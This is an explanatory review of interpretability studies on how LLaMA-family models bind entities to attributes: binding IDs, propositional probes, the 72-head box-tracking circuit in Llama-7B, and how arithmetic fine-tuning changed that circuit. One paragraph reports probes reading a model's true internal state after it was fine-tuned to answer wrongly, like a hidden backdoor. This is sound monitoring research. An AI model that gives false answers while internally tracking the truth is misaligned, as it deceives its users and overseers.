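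Feng and Steinhardt also tried statements with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". They kept one part constant, asked about the second and had the model supply the third. In all six arrangements, swapping one set of IDs lowered accuracy to 0.03 or less, and swapping both restored it to at least 0.99. These scores are slightly better than those for CAPITALS, perhaps because the model only has to copy the answer from the text.

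### The binding subspace

If the IDs were a set of separate labels, the model would need only a few valid ID vectors. Feng and Steinhardt tested whether other vectors also work, using LLaMA-13B because it takes less computation than the 30B model. They first gave both pairs the same ID by subtracting the estimated differences from the second pair, and accuracy fell to chance. They then added a different candidate ID to each pair and checked whether the model could tell the pairs apart again.

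Each candidate was a combination of two directions, one from the first ID to the second and the other from the first to the third. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two candidates were close together but was consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations well outside the triangle formed by the three original IDs. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that valid IDs fill a continuous binding subspace, in which the distance between two IDs determines how well the model can distinguish them. The experiment covers only a two-dimensional slice of the model's vector space, so it doesn't show how large the whole subspace is.

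The researchers next tested whether IDs from one task work in another. Using LLaMA-30B and CAPITALS texts with three pairs, they erased the differences between the IDs, then added back differences estimated from another task. If the tasks use the same IDs, this should restore accuracy.

| Source of the ID vectors | What the source task pairs | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | People and countries, one pair per sentence | 0.88 |
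| PARALLEL | People and countries, all names first | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | People and foods | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | Colors and shapes | 0.71 |
| BIOS | People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Zero vectors | – | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | – | 0.31 |

Chance is 0.33. The vectors from SHAPES work fairly well even though that task involves no people or places. The BIOS result is much weaker. Its attributes are usually a whole sentence long, so an ID estimated at a single token may miss much of the binding information. For this reason, Feng and Steinhardt had not expected attribute interventions to work on BIOS.

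The result for PARALLEL rules out the explanation that an ID just marks which sentence a token is in, because its texts put both pairs in one sentence, as in "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". "Respectively" comes after the two countries, so the model has to assign their IDs before reading it, presumably by their order. All five tasks also number their pairs from first to last. Good transfer is therefore evidence that the IDs are not specific to a subject, but it can't show whether they represent anything beyond order.

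Feng and Steinhardt tested Pythia and LLaMA models on CAPITALS with three person-country pairs, changing the IDs so that the model should match each person with another person's country. The interventions worked better in larger models, and Feng and Steinhardt report that only the larger models exhibited binding IDs. Llama-7B is the smallest LLaMA model, so we should expect its scores to be lower than the near-perfect scores of LLaMA-30B.

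### Direct binding in a multiple-choice task

Models also learn solutions other than binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found one in a task that asks the model to classify a film review as positive or negative by giving the letter of the right option. The options come before the review, for example "C: Negative" on one line and "A: Positive" on the next, so the model has to store which letter goes with which option before it processes the review. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this task, so they used Tulu-13B, which is fine-tuned to follow instructions.

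They compared two lists of options:

- "C: Negative" followed by "A: Positive"
- "A: Negative" followed by "C: Positive"

"Negative" comes first in both lists, so under the binding ID hypothesis the vectors at that word should encode "Negative" and ID 0 in each. Copying them from one list to the other should make no difference. But when the researchers copied only the vectors at the ends of the lines, starting from the "ative" of "Negative", the model switched almost completely to the letters of the other list. Those vectors must contain the letter itself, or something equivalent to it. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

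They don't establish why the model uses direct binding here. It doesn't seem to be enough that the letter comes before the option, which lets the model copy the letter forward, because "Alice" also comes before "France" and factorizability holds there. The comparison changes the model along with the task, so instruction tuning, the smaller size or the format of the options could each be responsible. Separating them would require running both tasks on the same model.

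### How the model makes and matches the IDs

The experiments show how the model stores a pairing after it has read the text, but not how the IDs get there or how the model uses them to answer. Feng and Steinhardt kept the other vectors in the text frozen so that a change at "France" could not affect how the model processed "Thailand". They also edited all layers together, so their results don't show in which layer the IDs first appear or which component writes them.

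Matching the IDs must take several operations. The model has to connect "Alice" in the question with "Alice" in the text, get her ID, and find the country with the same ID. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that some attention heads might compare ID vectors, because query-key matching can measure how similar two vectors are, but they did not look for such heads. Prakash and colleagues, working on a related task at the same time, traced the heads in Llama-7B that carry position information.

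CAPITALS also requires factual recall, which the study did not trace. The text gives Bob's country, but the answer is its capital, so the model must use its weights to get from "Thailand" to "Bangkok". It could do this at "Thailand", because the words "capital city of" come before it, or later, after the question has selected a country. The mean interventions would work either way, since they change only the ID part of the vector. They are good evidence about binding, but a full account of CAPITALS would also have to include the recall. FRUITS and SHAPES don't require factual recall, since the answer is already in the text.

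### Reading the pairings with propositional probes

If bound tokens have matching IDs, researchers should be able to read the pairings from a model's vectors without asking it anything. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a tool to do this for Tulu-2-13B, a 40-layer, instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Each of their texts describes two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favorite food. The tool should return six propositions per text, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

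It first applies a simple classifier for each kind of word to the vector at every token after layer 20. The country classifier has one direction for each country. It chooses the direction that best matches the vector, or reports no country if every match is below a threshold. The tool then assigns each attribute to the name with the highest binding similarity,

d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

where z_s and z_t are the vectors at two tokens after layer 15. U contains 50 directions out of the 5,120 dimensions of the residual stream, and S gives the strength of each. The formula compares the two vectors only along those directions. For "Laos", the similarity should be higher with "Alice" than with "Bob".

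The researchers obtained the directions from second derivatives of the model's output. These can measure the joint effect of a change at a name and a change at an attribute, which is what binding depends on. To check that the model uses the directions, they took texts about three people and swapped two names' vector components along these directions. The model's answers swapped accordingly, even when the third person was involved, although the derivatives came from texts about only two people. A subspace found by gradient descent could swap the first two people but not the second and third, and random subspaces couldn't swap the pairings without also swapping the content.

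Feng and colleagues developed the probes on texts made from simple templates, then tested them on versions that another language model had rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. They compared the probes' results with those from prompting Tulu-2-13B directly. Exact match is the share of texts with all six propositions correct. The overlap score is the number of correct propositions divided by the number that appear in the true set, the predicted set, or both.

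| Texts | Asking: exact match | Asking: overlap | Probes: exact match | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
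| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

A useful baseline is an overlap of 0.33, which a probe would score if it identified every attribute but assigned them all to one person. It would get three of six propositions right, and the true and predicted sets together would contain nine. When the researchers replaced their 50 directions with random ones or with directions found by gradient descent, the overlap was between 0.29 and 0.39, so the much higher scores in the table depend on the binding directions. Some of the remaining errors come from the word classifiers, since the food classifier found the right set of foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories.

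Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text correctly even when their answers about it are wrong. The test that instructs the model to "always answer the opposite" is only modest evidence for this, because a model has to keep track of the truth to state the opposite. The last row is more interesting because there the researchers had fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts, as a hidden backdoor might. The probes still recovered most of the propositions, but their exact-match score fell from 0.26 to 0.09, so the fine-tuning had affected the information the probes read, or at least the form in which the model stored it.

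Another test, of gender bias, used texts that stated the gender of people in stereotypically male and female jobs, to see whether the model would follow the text or the stereotype. Probing was much less biased than asking the model directly, but still showed some bias. Feng and colleagues infer that stereotypes influence both how the model forms the pairings and how it answers questions about them.

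The probes cover only a small, fixed vocabulary of 14 to 60 values for each kind of word. In texts about three people, the similarity score doesn't clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swapping along the same directions changes their pairings. The 50 directions may include some that aren't involved in binding, or leave out some that are. Feng and colleagues think the method may be too noisy for texts with more than two people.

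### Later work on the binding subspace

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another subspace that encodes relational bindings. Its position varies between texts, but adding the same shift to every vector brings the different versions closer together. Its overall structure also stays intact when the researchers shuffle the text or remove parts of it. If the IDs that Feng and Steinhardt studied behave the same way, this would help explain why their interventions work using only the differences between IDs, since a shift common to all IDs cancels out when one ID is subtracted from another. The paper also reports that its subspace captures the binding in the kind of gender example used with propositional probes.

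Pairings are harder to probe when they change within a text, for example when someone moves an object to another box. Feng and colleagues had suggested extending their probes to such cases. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained classifiers to read the state of the boxes from the vectors of Llama-3.1-70B, which is larger than the other models discussed here. The model did not consistently encode the overall state at the final token, so a probe for changing texts may have to collect information from several earlier positions and compute the current pairings itself.

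## The attention-head circuit for box contents in Llama-7B

Feng and Steinhardt's experiments show what a model stores at an entity and its attribute, but not which components use the stored pairing to answer a question. Prakash and colleagues worked back from Llama-7B's answers about the contents of boxes to the attention heads that produce them. They found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups, each of which acts at one particular token of the prompt.

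### The box task

Each prompt describes seven boxes with one object in each, then ends with an incomplete sentence about one of them. If the apple is in Box F, for example, the model should complete "Box F contains the" with "apple". The box labels are random letters, and every object is a single token. Llama-7B's accuracy was 0.66 over 500 prompts, compared with 0.14 for choosing among the seven objects at random.

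The task is a simpler version of a test from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Their prompts also have seven boxes, but a box can hold up to three objects, and up to 12 operations then add, remove or move objects. At the end of each prompt, the model has to give the exact contents of one box. Kim and Schuster asked about every box after the initial description and after each operation, which makes 91 questions per scenario.

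Prakash and colleagues left out the operations, so the initial description always contains the answer. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) classes such questions as trivial because they can be answered by copying from the description. Kim and Schuster had shown why it matters whether a question is trivial when they reanalysed an earlier study of beakers of colored liquid. In that study, a classifier trained on a model's internal vectors had seemed to identify the beakers' states quite well. Their reanalysis found it was right in 86.8% of the cases where the beaker had not changed or was empty at the end, but in only 3.1% of the others.

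Prakash and colleagues used a version of the task that is a little harder than "trivial" suggests. In Kim and Schuster's standard wording, the description has the same form as the question ("Box F contains the apple"), so a model can find the earlier "Box F contains the" and copy the next word, as induction heads do. Prakash and colleagues put the object first, so the model has to use the label to retrieve a word that came before it.

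### Working backwards from the answer

To find the heads, they used path patching. They paired each of 300 prompts with a noise prompt that had random objects, labels and question. They then fed one head's output from the noise run along a single path in the original run, and calculated

score = (p_patch − p_org) / p_org

where p_org is the normal probability of the right object and p_patch is its probability after the change. If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. They kept the paths with the most negative scores.

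The search began with paths that lead directly from a head to the output. This identified the Group A heads, which act at the final "the" and attend mainly to the correct object. The next search, for heads that affect Group A, identified Group B, which acts at the same token and changes Group A's queries, and therefore where Group A attends. Group B gets its information from the label in the question, where Group C acts. Group C gets information from the earlier mention of the same label, where Group D acts.

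The scores rank the heads but don't determine how many to include. Prakash and colleagues took 50, 10, 25 and 5 heads for Groups A to D, 90 in total, then used the minimality test to drop those that contribute almost nothing. For each head, they switched off up to 30% of the other heads in its group, choosing those whose absence made the head matter most. Wang and colleagues had mostly switched off a head's whole class for this test. That wouldn't work for a group as large as A, because no single head could make up for the loss of all the others.

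The table lists the 72 remaining heads, with layers numbered from 0 to 31. "First F" is the label in the description and "second F" is the label in the question.

| Group | Name | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Layers | Heads before pruning | Heads after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Structure Readers | First F | Its own clause | 8–12 | 5 | 5 |
| C | Position Detectors | Second F | First F | 1–13 | 25 | 20 |
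| B | Position Transmitters | Final "the" | Second F | 11–19 | 10 | 7 |
| A | Value Fetchers | Final "the" | "apple" | 14–29 | 50 | 40 |

In this account of the question about Box F, the Structure Readers at the first F attend to the words of their own clause, "The apple is in Box". At the second F, the Position Detectors attend to the first F and pick up a signal for its clause's position in the list, which here is first. At the final "the", the Position Transmitters copy this signal from the second F. The signal enters the queries of the Value Fetchers, which attend to "apple" and copy it to the output. The model thus uses the label to locate the object, then copies the object directly from its own token without passing it through either F.

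An attention-knockout experiment supports the same route. Prakash and colleagues blocked attention between two positions in every layer, then unblocked one layer at a time to see when the model recovered. The final token had to attend to the second F in earlier layers and to the object in later ones. The second F had to attend to the first F. Blocking attention from the final token to a random earlier position did not hurt performance.

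The published list of heads complicates this account slightly. It contains 67 different heads, or 6.5% of the model's 1,024, because four heads belong to more than one group. A head in layer 11, for example, acts at the first F, the second F and the final "the". Eight of the 20 Position Detectors are in layer 8 or below, too early to use the output of the Structure Readers, the earliest of which are in layer 8. At most 12 Position Detectors can therefore use that output.

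The exact list of heads may also matter less than the route information takes through the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used an automatic method to find circuits for a copying task in five sizes of Pythia model, with a separate search for each of four token-frequency bands. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found for one band also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to at least three of the four bands recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy. A circuit found by one search may therefore be one of several that would pass the same tests.

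### What each group carries

Path patching shows that a head matters but not what information it carries. To find out, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues had developed this method on LLaMA-13B in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023). A desideratum is a set of examples, each with an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer that the model should give if the right components are patched. The method searches for components that make the model produce the target answer when their outputs are taken from the alternate prompt.

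Each candidate head gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

w · v + (1 − w) · v_alt

where v is its output in the original run and v_alt is its output in the alternate run. A weight of 1 leaves the head alone and a weight of 0 replaces its output entirely. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to minimise

loss = −logit(target) + λ Σ(1 − w)

The first term rewards a higher score for the target, and the second penalises patching many heads. Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 gives the final selection. The method can find a set of heads that changes the answer only when they are patched together, which patching heads one by one would miss.

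The result depends on which examples the researchers choose. Davies and colleagues were looking for the components that fetch the value of a variable in a sum. When they required only that the answer change with the variable, the method selected ten MLP layers late in the network, which probably write the result of the sum. They then also required that replacing addition with subtraction in the alternate prompt make no difference, and the method selected nine attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP layer.

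Prakash and colleagues tested whether each group of attention heads in the box circuit carries the object, the box label or the position. Their illustrations use three boxes instead of seven. The original text puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X, so the normal answer is "document". The alternate text puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. Only the question in the alternate text changes between the three tests.

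| Test | Alternate text asks about | Target | Why this is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B | cup | The patched heads bring the object itself |
| Label | Box Y | pot | The heads bring the label Y, which is the pot's box in the original text |
| Position | Box C | cross | The heads bring "third", and the cross is third in the original text |

The position test helps distinguish between three hypotheses about what the heads carry. If they carry the object, the model would answer "computer". If they carry the label C, they would have nothing to match in the original text. The model should answer "cross", which is not the normal answer to either prompt, only if the heads carry a signal for the third position.

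Prakash and colleagues searched each group separately, using 1,000 training examples per test. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object. Five of the seven Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried the position. Patching the selected heads on new examples confirmed these as the groups' main roles. The Structure Readers had little effect in any of the three tests, and Prakash and colleagues say their function remains a mystery. Their name comes only from their attention pattern, which doesn't show what information they take from the clauses they attend to.

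"Position" could mean several things, such as the number of tokens from the start or the place in the list. In a further experiment, Prakash and colleagues varied the layout of the alternate text and patched the Position Transmitters. They measured how often the model named the object in the corresponding place in the original text. These are most of the results:

| Change to the alternate text | Accuracy |
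|---|---|
| Extra words between object and box | 0.38 |
| No commas between clauses | 0.38 |
| General remark before the list | 0.35 |
| Extra box at the end | 0.31 |
| Extra box at the start, not counted in the target | 0.25 |
| Three other box labels mentioned before the right clause | 0.20 |
| "is not in Box G" instead of "is in Box G" | 0.18 |
| "Box C contains the disk" instead of "the disk is in Box C" | 0.16 |
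| Control with the target taken from the wrong clause | 0.16 |

Extra words hardly affect the transfer, so the signal is unlikely to be a count of tokens. An extra box at the start does affect it, which is consistent with the model counting boxes from the beginning of the list. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model numbers the pairings and also tracks how the text relates each object to its box, since a negation or reversed order disrupts the transfer. This scheme resembles Feng and Steinhardt's order-based binding IDs, but Prakash and colleagues leave open how the two are related.

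The accuracies are also low. Patching the Position Transmitters gave the predicted object at most 38% of the time. This must be partly because Llama-7B often fails at the task even without patching. Other heads may also carry the original position to the final token, where it competes with the patched one. The completeness tests give some evidence for such a second route.

### Faithful but incomplete

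When Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the circuit scored 0.66, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness is 1.00. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token scored 0.00. Choosing at random among the listed objects would score 0.14, so the random circuits must usually output something not on the list.

The completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, shows some gaps.

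| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Value Fetchers (A) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Position Transmitters (B) | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Position Detectors (C) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Structure Readers (D) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Ten random subsets, average | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

These gaps are compatible with a faithfulness of 1.00. When all 40 Value Fetchers are in place, it doesn't matter whether other heads could also bring the object to the output. Removing the Value Fetchers leaves the circuit with no way to copy the object, but the full model still has hundreds of other heads, and some of them evidently produce the right object in 19% of cases.

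Prakash and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gaps. The circuit may be missing heads that normally take part in the task, or some heads may be backups, like those in GPT-2 small, which take over only when others are disabled. The scores are consistent with both explanations, because removing a group of heads would also activate any backups for it. Distinguishing the two would require measuring what the heads outside the circuit contribute while the circuit's own heads are still working.

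The 0.19 is also hard to interpret because it is close to chance. Heads outside the circuit might occasionally identify the right object, or they might just promote any object in the list, which would give the right answer one time in seven. Knowing how often the damaged model named a wrong object from the list would help distinguish these possibilities.

The results for Groups B and C are more informative. If the seven Position Transmitters were the only route from the second F to the final token, removing them should do about as much harm as removing the Position Detectors that supply the signal. But the full model's accuracy is 0.23 without the transmitters and only 0.04 without the detectors, so some of the information probably takes another route. The comparison is imperfect because removing 20 heads may do more general damage than removing seven. Group C has a low score, but both of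 its accuracies are near zero. The test therefore shows that nothing replaces these heads, but it can't reveal missing heads elsewhere in the circuit.

Removing the Structure Readers does surprisingly little harm. The full model's score drops only from 0.66 to 0.58. The circuit, which then has no intact head at the first F, still scores 0.46, over three times chance. Prakash and colleagues don't explain how it finds the right clause. The averages that replace the missing heads may be helping. All the prompts have the same layout, so if the averages were taken separately at each token position, the one at the third label would still differ from the one at the fifth, and the circuit would get position information from heads it supposedly excludes.

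Prakash and colleagues tested only whole groups and random subsets. They did not search for the worst subset, the method that revealed the largest gaps in GPT-2 small. Their largest score, 0.21, is therefore a lower bound on how incomplete the Llama-7B circuit is, and it is already about a third of the model's accuracy.

The faithfulness figure may hide errors, because a circuit can match the full model's accuracy by coincidence if the gain from leaving out harmful heads offsets the loss from leaving out helpful ones. Prakash and colleagues kept only heads that help the model, so their circuit omits any that work against the right answer. Such heads seem to exist, since a larger circuit they found in a fine-tuned version of the model scores 0.77 when run in Llama-7B, well above the full model's 0.66.

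### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit contains only attention heads because Prakash and colleagues wanted to know how information moves between tokens. They kept all 32 MLP layers intact, so the score of 0.66 came from 72 heads plus every MLP layer in the model. Those layers could be essential, for example by turning the signal from the Position Transmitters into a form that the Value Fetchers can use in their queries. Davies and colleagues included MLP layers in their search in LLaMA-13B, and one of the ten components it selected was an MLP layer, but they did not work out what that layer does.

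The circuit also doesn't explain why Llama-7B gets a third of the prompts wrong. The position signal might be too weak, the Value Fetchers might attend to a neighbouring object, or a harmful head might outweigh them. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the circuit and the model fail on the same prompts, since two systems that are each right 66% of the time could both be right on as few as 32% of prompts. Prakash and colleagues report averages, not the prompt-by-prompt agreement that Zhang and colleagues later measured for the GPT-2 small circuit. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B make fewer errors, and later work on longer lists examines where order becomes unreliable.

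Nothing in the task changes after the initial description, so the circuit doesn't show how a model updates a box's contents. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* studies this, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, which was further trained on code. Using path patching, the researchers found the same four kinds of heads in both this model and Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that the route isn't specific to Llama-7B. In CodeLlama-13B, the circuit for the initial description has 45, 26, 25 and 10 heads in Groups A to D.

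They then traced a second circuit for objects that an operation adds later, as in "Put the watch into Box 1". The two circuits share many heads in Groups A and B but few in C and D. Yet when the researchers replaced Group D in one circuit with Group D from the other, accuracy held up better than when they swapped any other group. They infer that both versions of Group D bind the objects in a clause to its box label. This is the best available suggestion for what the Structure Readers do, but the evidence is that two sets of heads are interchangeable in another model, and the researchers did not read out what the heads write.

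The model can handle an added object with much the same lookup it uses for the initial description, but not a removed one, because the lookup would still return that object. CodeLlama-13B seems to mark the object as removed without regard to the box. When the researchers erased this mark at the object's token in early layers, the model named the object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box label did not have this effect.

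The researchers tested for mistakes the model should make if the mark does not depend on the box. In one test, the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, which has no hat. Asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the hat in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. In another test, an object is removed and later put into a different box. CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did so only 1% of the time. Erasing the mark fixed 66% of CodeLlama-13B's errors in the first test and 24% in the second, where the model also has to get the order of the operations right.

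The same may not be true of Llama-7B. In models without special training on code, the researchers found signs of this box-independent removal in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B but not in Llama-2-7B, the tested model most closely related to Llama-7B. They also tried to trace a more specific circuit for removal but failed, even in CodeLlama-13B.

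## What fine-tuning changed in the Llama-7B entity-tracking circuit

Llama-7B gets about a third of the box prompts wrong. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned (trained further) on arithmetic problems, get only 18% wrong. Prakash and colleagues compared the models' circuits to explain the improvement, and concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced a mechanism that Llama-7B already had.

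Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data using different methods. Goat's training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. FLoat's training could change every weight. Both models score 0.82 on the box task, compared with 0.66 for Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B, which is Llama-7B fine-tuned on chatbot conversations that users shared online, scores 0.67, so this training made no clear difference.

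### Which kinds of training help

Kim and Schuster had suspected that training on code was important for entity tracking, because GPT-3.5 could track entities to some extent and the similar GPT-3 could not. Writing correct code requires tracking the values of variables, which is much like tracking the contents of boxes. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* tested this on pairs of open models that differ only in their additional training. Code training clearly helped the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, including on boxes whose contents had changed. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gained little. With or without the code training, it did not beat a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned with a box once an operation had affected that box.

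The same study retested FLoat on Kim and Schuster's original task and found no overall benefit from arithmetic.

| Boxes asked about | Llama-7B accuracy | FLoat-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since the description | 97.9% | 89.3% |
| Changed at least once | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| All | 28.7% | 27.6% |

Differences between the two versions of the task could explain the conflict. The original prompt includes two worked examples and, unlike Prakash and colleagues' version, puts the label before the object, which lets Llama-7B copy the answer almost perfectly. FLoat's advantage may therefore be specific to finding a word that comes before its label, and it doesn't seem to extend to tracking changes.

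Other models with mathematical training improved slightly at most. Llemma 34B, for example, scored 47.9% on boxes whose contents had changed, compared with 45.5% for the code model it was built on. Some of these comparisons unfairly favor code training, because one of the mathematical datasets was only 1.5 gigabytes, while Code Llama's extra training used 500 billion tokens.

Fine-tuning can also raise scores by making a model better at expressing what it already tracks. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories in which people move objects around. They asked where an object ended up, and also checked whether the model gave the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Training OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their accuracy on the direct question by up to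 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve the probability test, where the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. (A Pythia model with only 410 million parameters and no fine-tuning performed about as well as people on the probability test, so simple tracking doesn't require specialised code training.)

Prakash and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model predicted the right object as the next token. Some of Goat's gain could therefore come from being more likely to name any listed object, whether right or wrong. Comparing the probabilities of only the seven listed objects would test this.

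### The original circuit in the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues ran the 72 heads of the Llama-7B circuit in each fine-tuned model, with every other head mean-ablated. They also searched Goat and FLoat for circuits of their own, found 175 heads in each, and ran these larger circuits in all four models. The table gives accuracies over 500 prompts, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

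| Model | Full model | Llama-7B circuit | Goat circuit | FLoat circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The Llama-7B circuit has a faithfulness of 0.97 in Vicuna, 0.89 in Goat and 0.88 in FLoat. Random circuits with the same number of heads score 0.02 or less in every model. In Goat, the original 72 heads reach an accuracy of 0.73, which is 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained from fine-tuning. The other 9 points require heads outside the original circuit. The 7 points may come from improved MLP layers rather than improved heads, because all the MLP layers stay active in these tests.

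The heads also seem to have kept their roles. Prakash and colleagues identified the heads that carry the object or its position in the list in Llama-7B, and repeated the patching tests on them in the fine-tuned models. The Value Fetchers still carried the object, and the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters still carried its position. The Value Fetchers were more effective than in Llama-7B, with an improvement of 20% in Goat. The position heads performed about the same in Vicuna and Goat as in Llama-7B, and better in FLoat.

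### Copying activations between models

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. This method runs two models on the same prompt, rather than one model on two prompts as in ordinary patching, so any difference between the saved vectors comes from the models' weights.

Suppose the prompt asks about Box F, which contains the apple. The researchers run Goat on it and save the outputs of its Position Transmitter heads at the final "the". They then run Llama-7B on the same prompt, replacing the output of each of those heads with the saved output of the same head in Goat. The rest of Llama-7B runs with its own weights, and the researchers record whether it predicts "apple". They repeat this over many prompts and for each group of heads. If Llama-7B's accuracy rises, Goat's outputs must be more useful for the task than the ones they replaced.

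For most groups, the researchers copied only the heads that the masking method had linked to the group's main role. In Goat, these were 56 Value Fetchers, 15 Position Transmitters and 18 Position Detectors. The researchers copied all 39 Structure Readers because they did not know what those heads do.

Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also improved accuracy substantially. Prakash and colleagues report no such gain from the other two groups. They infer that the fine-tuned models send a better position signal and retrieve a better representation of the object.

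The Value Fetcher result is weaker evidence than it appears, because we should expect full recovery even if fine-tuning had left these heads' own weights unchanged. The heads write the object itself, so copying their outputs from Goat comes close to copying Goat's answer. Their outputs also reflect everything Goat computed earlier, including in its MLP layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly describes activation patching between models as a way to find where information takes effect while a model runs, which may be different from where the responsible weights are.

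The Position Transmitter result is more informative because these heads mostly carry a position in the list. Llama-7B's Value Fetchers must use that signal to find the apple, and they do so better with Goat's signal than with Llama-7B's. The two models must therefore represent position similarly enough for one to use the other's signal. The gain also makes it unlikely that Goat merely has a stronger tendency to name objects. However, the experiment doesn't show why Goat's signal works better. It could be stronger, less noisy or more often correct. The training might have helped because arithmetic on long numbers also requires a model to find digits by their position, but Prakash and colleagues did not test this.

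Later studies show that the effect of copying vectors between models depends heavily on which part of the vector researchers copy. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) first copied a geometrically meaningful part of a fine-tuned model's vectors into the base model, and accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying instead a small set of directions in which the two models differed most raised accuracy to 73.0%. Sixteen such directions were enough to recover 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A similar analysis of the Position Transmitters could narrow down what fine-tuning changed in the position signal.

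Mixing two models can also have effects that neither has alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) copied vectors in both directions between base and fine-tuned models. In one case, vectors from the fine-tuned model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. Prakash and colleagues' result avoids the most obvious form of this problem, because Llama-7B with the copied Value Fetchers matches the fine-tuned models without overshooting them. But they copied only from the fine-tuned models to Llama-7B, so we don't know whether Llama-7B's position signal would make Goat worse.

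Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied the keys and values stored for earlier tokens in both directions between base and fine-tuned models. They tested three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours. Copying the fine-tuned model's vectors into the base model usually transferred habits such as always answering in German, and copying the base model's vectors into the fine-tuned model mostly removed them. Abilities such as extracting structured records from text mostly did not transfer, which suggests that they depend on the fine-tuned weights while the model produces its answer. The box results fit this pattern reasonably well. The two groups of heads whose outputs helped Llama-7B act at the final token, where it predicts the object, while the two groups without a reported gain act at earlier tokens.

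### Is it still the same mechanism?

The Goat and FLoat circuits have more than twice as many heads as the Llama-7B circuit. Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning added components, but they also started the search with 200 heads in Goat and FLoat, compared with 90 in Llama-7B.

| Group | Llama-7B: start, kept | Goat: start, kept | FLoat: start, kept | Llama-7B heads also in Goat's group | Llama-7B heads also in FLoat's group |
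|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Fetchers | 50, 40 | 80, 68 | 80, 68 | 27 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Position Transmitters | 10, 7 | 30, 28 | 30, 29 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Position Detectors | 25, 20 | 50, 40 | 50, 40 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Structure Readers | 5, 5 | 40, 39 | 40, 38 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning kept at least 70% of every group, so the final sizes depend heavily on the starting sizes. This is clearest for the Structure Readers, where pruning kept all 5 in Llama-7B and 39 of 40 in Goat. It might have kept nearly 40 in Llama-7B if it had started with that many.

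The Goat circuit scores 0.77 in Llama-7B, compared with 0.66 for the original circuit, which also suggests that many of the extra heads were already useful before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had created their roles from scratch, these heads should not help the model that wasn't fine-tuned.

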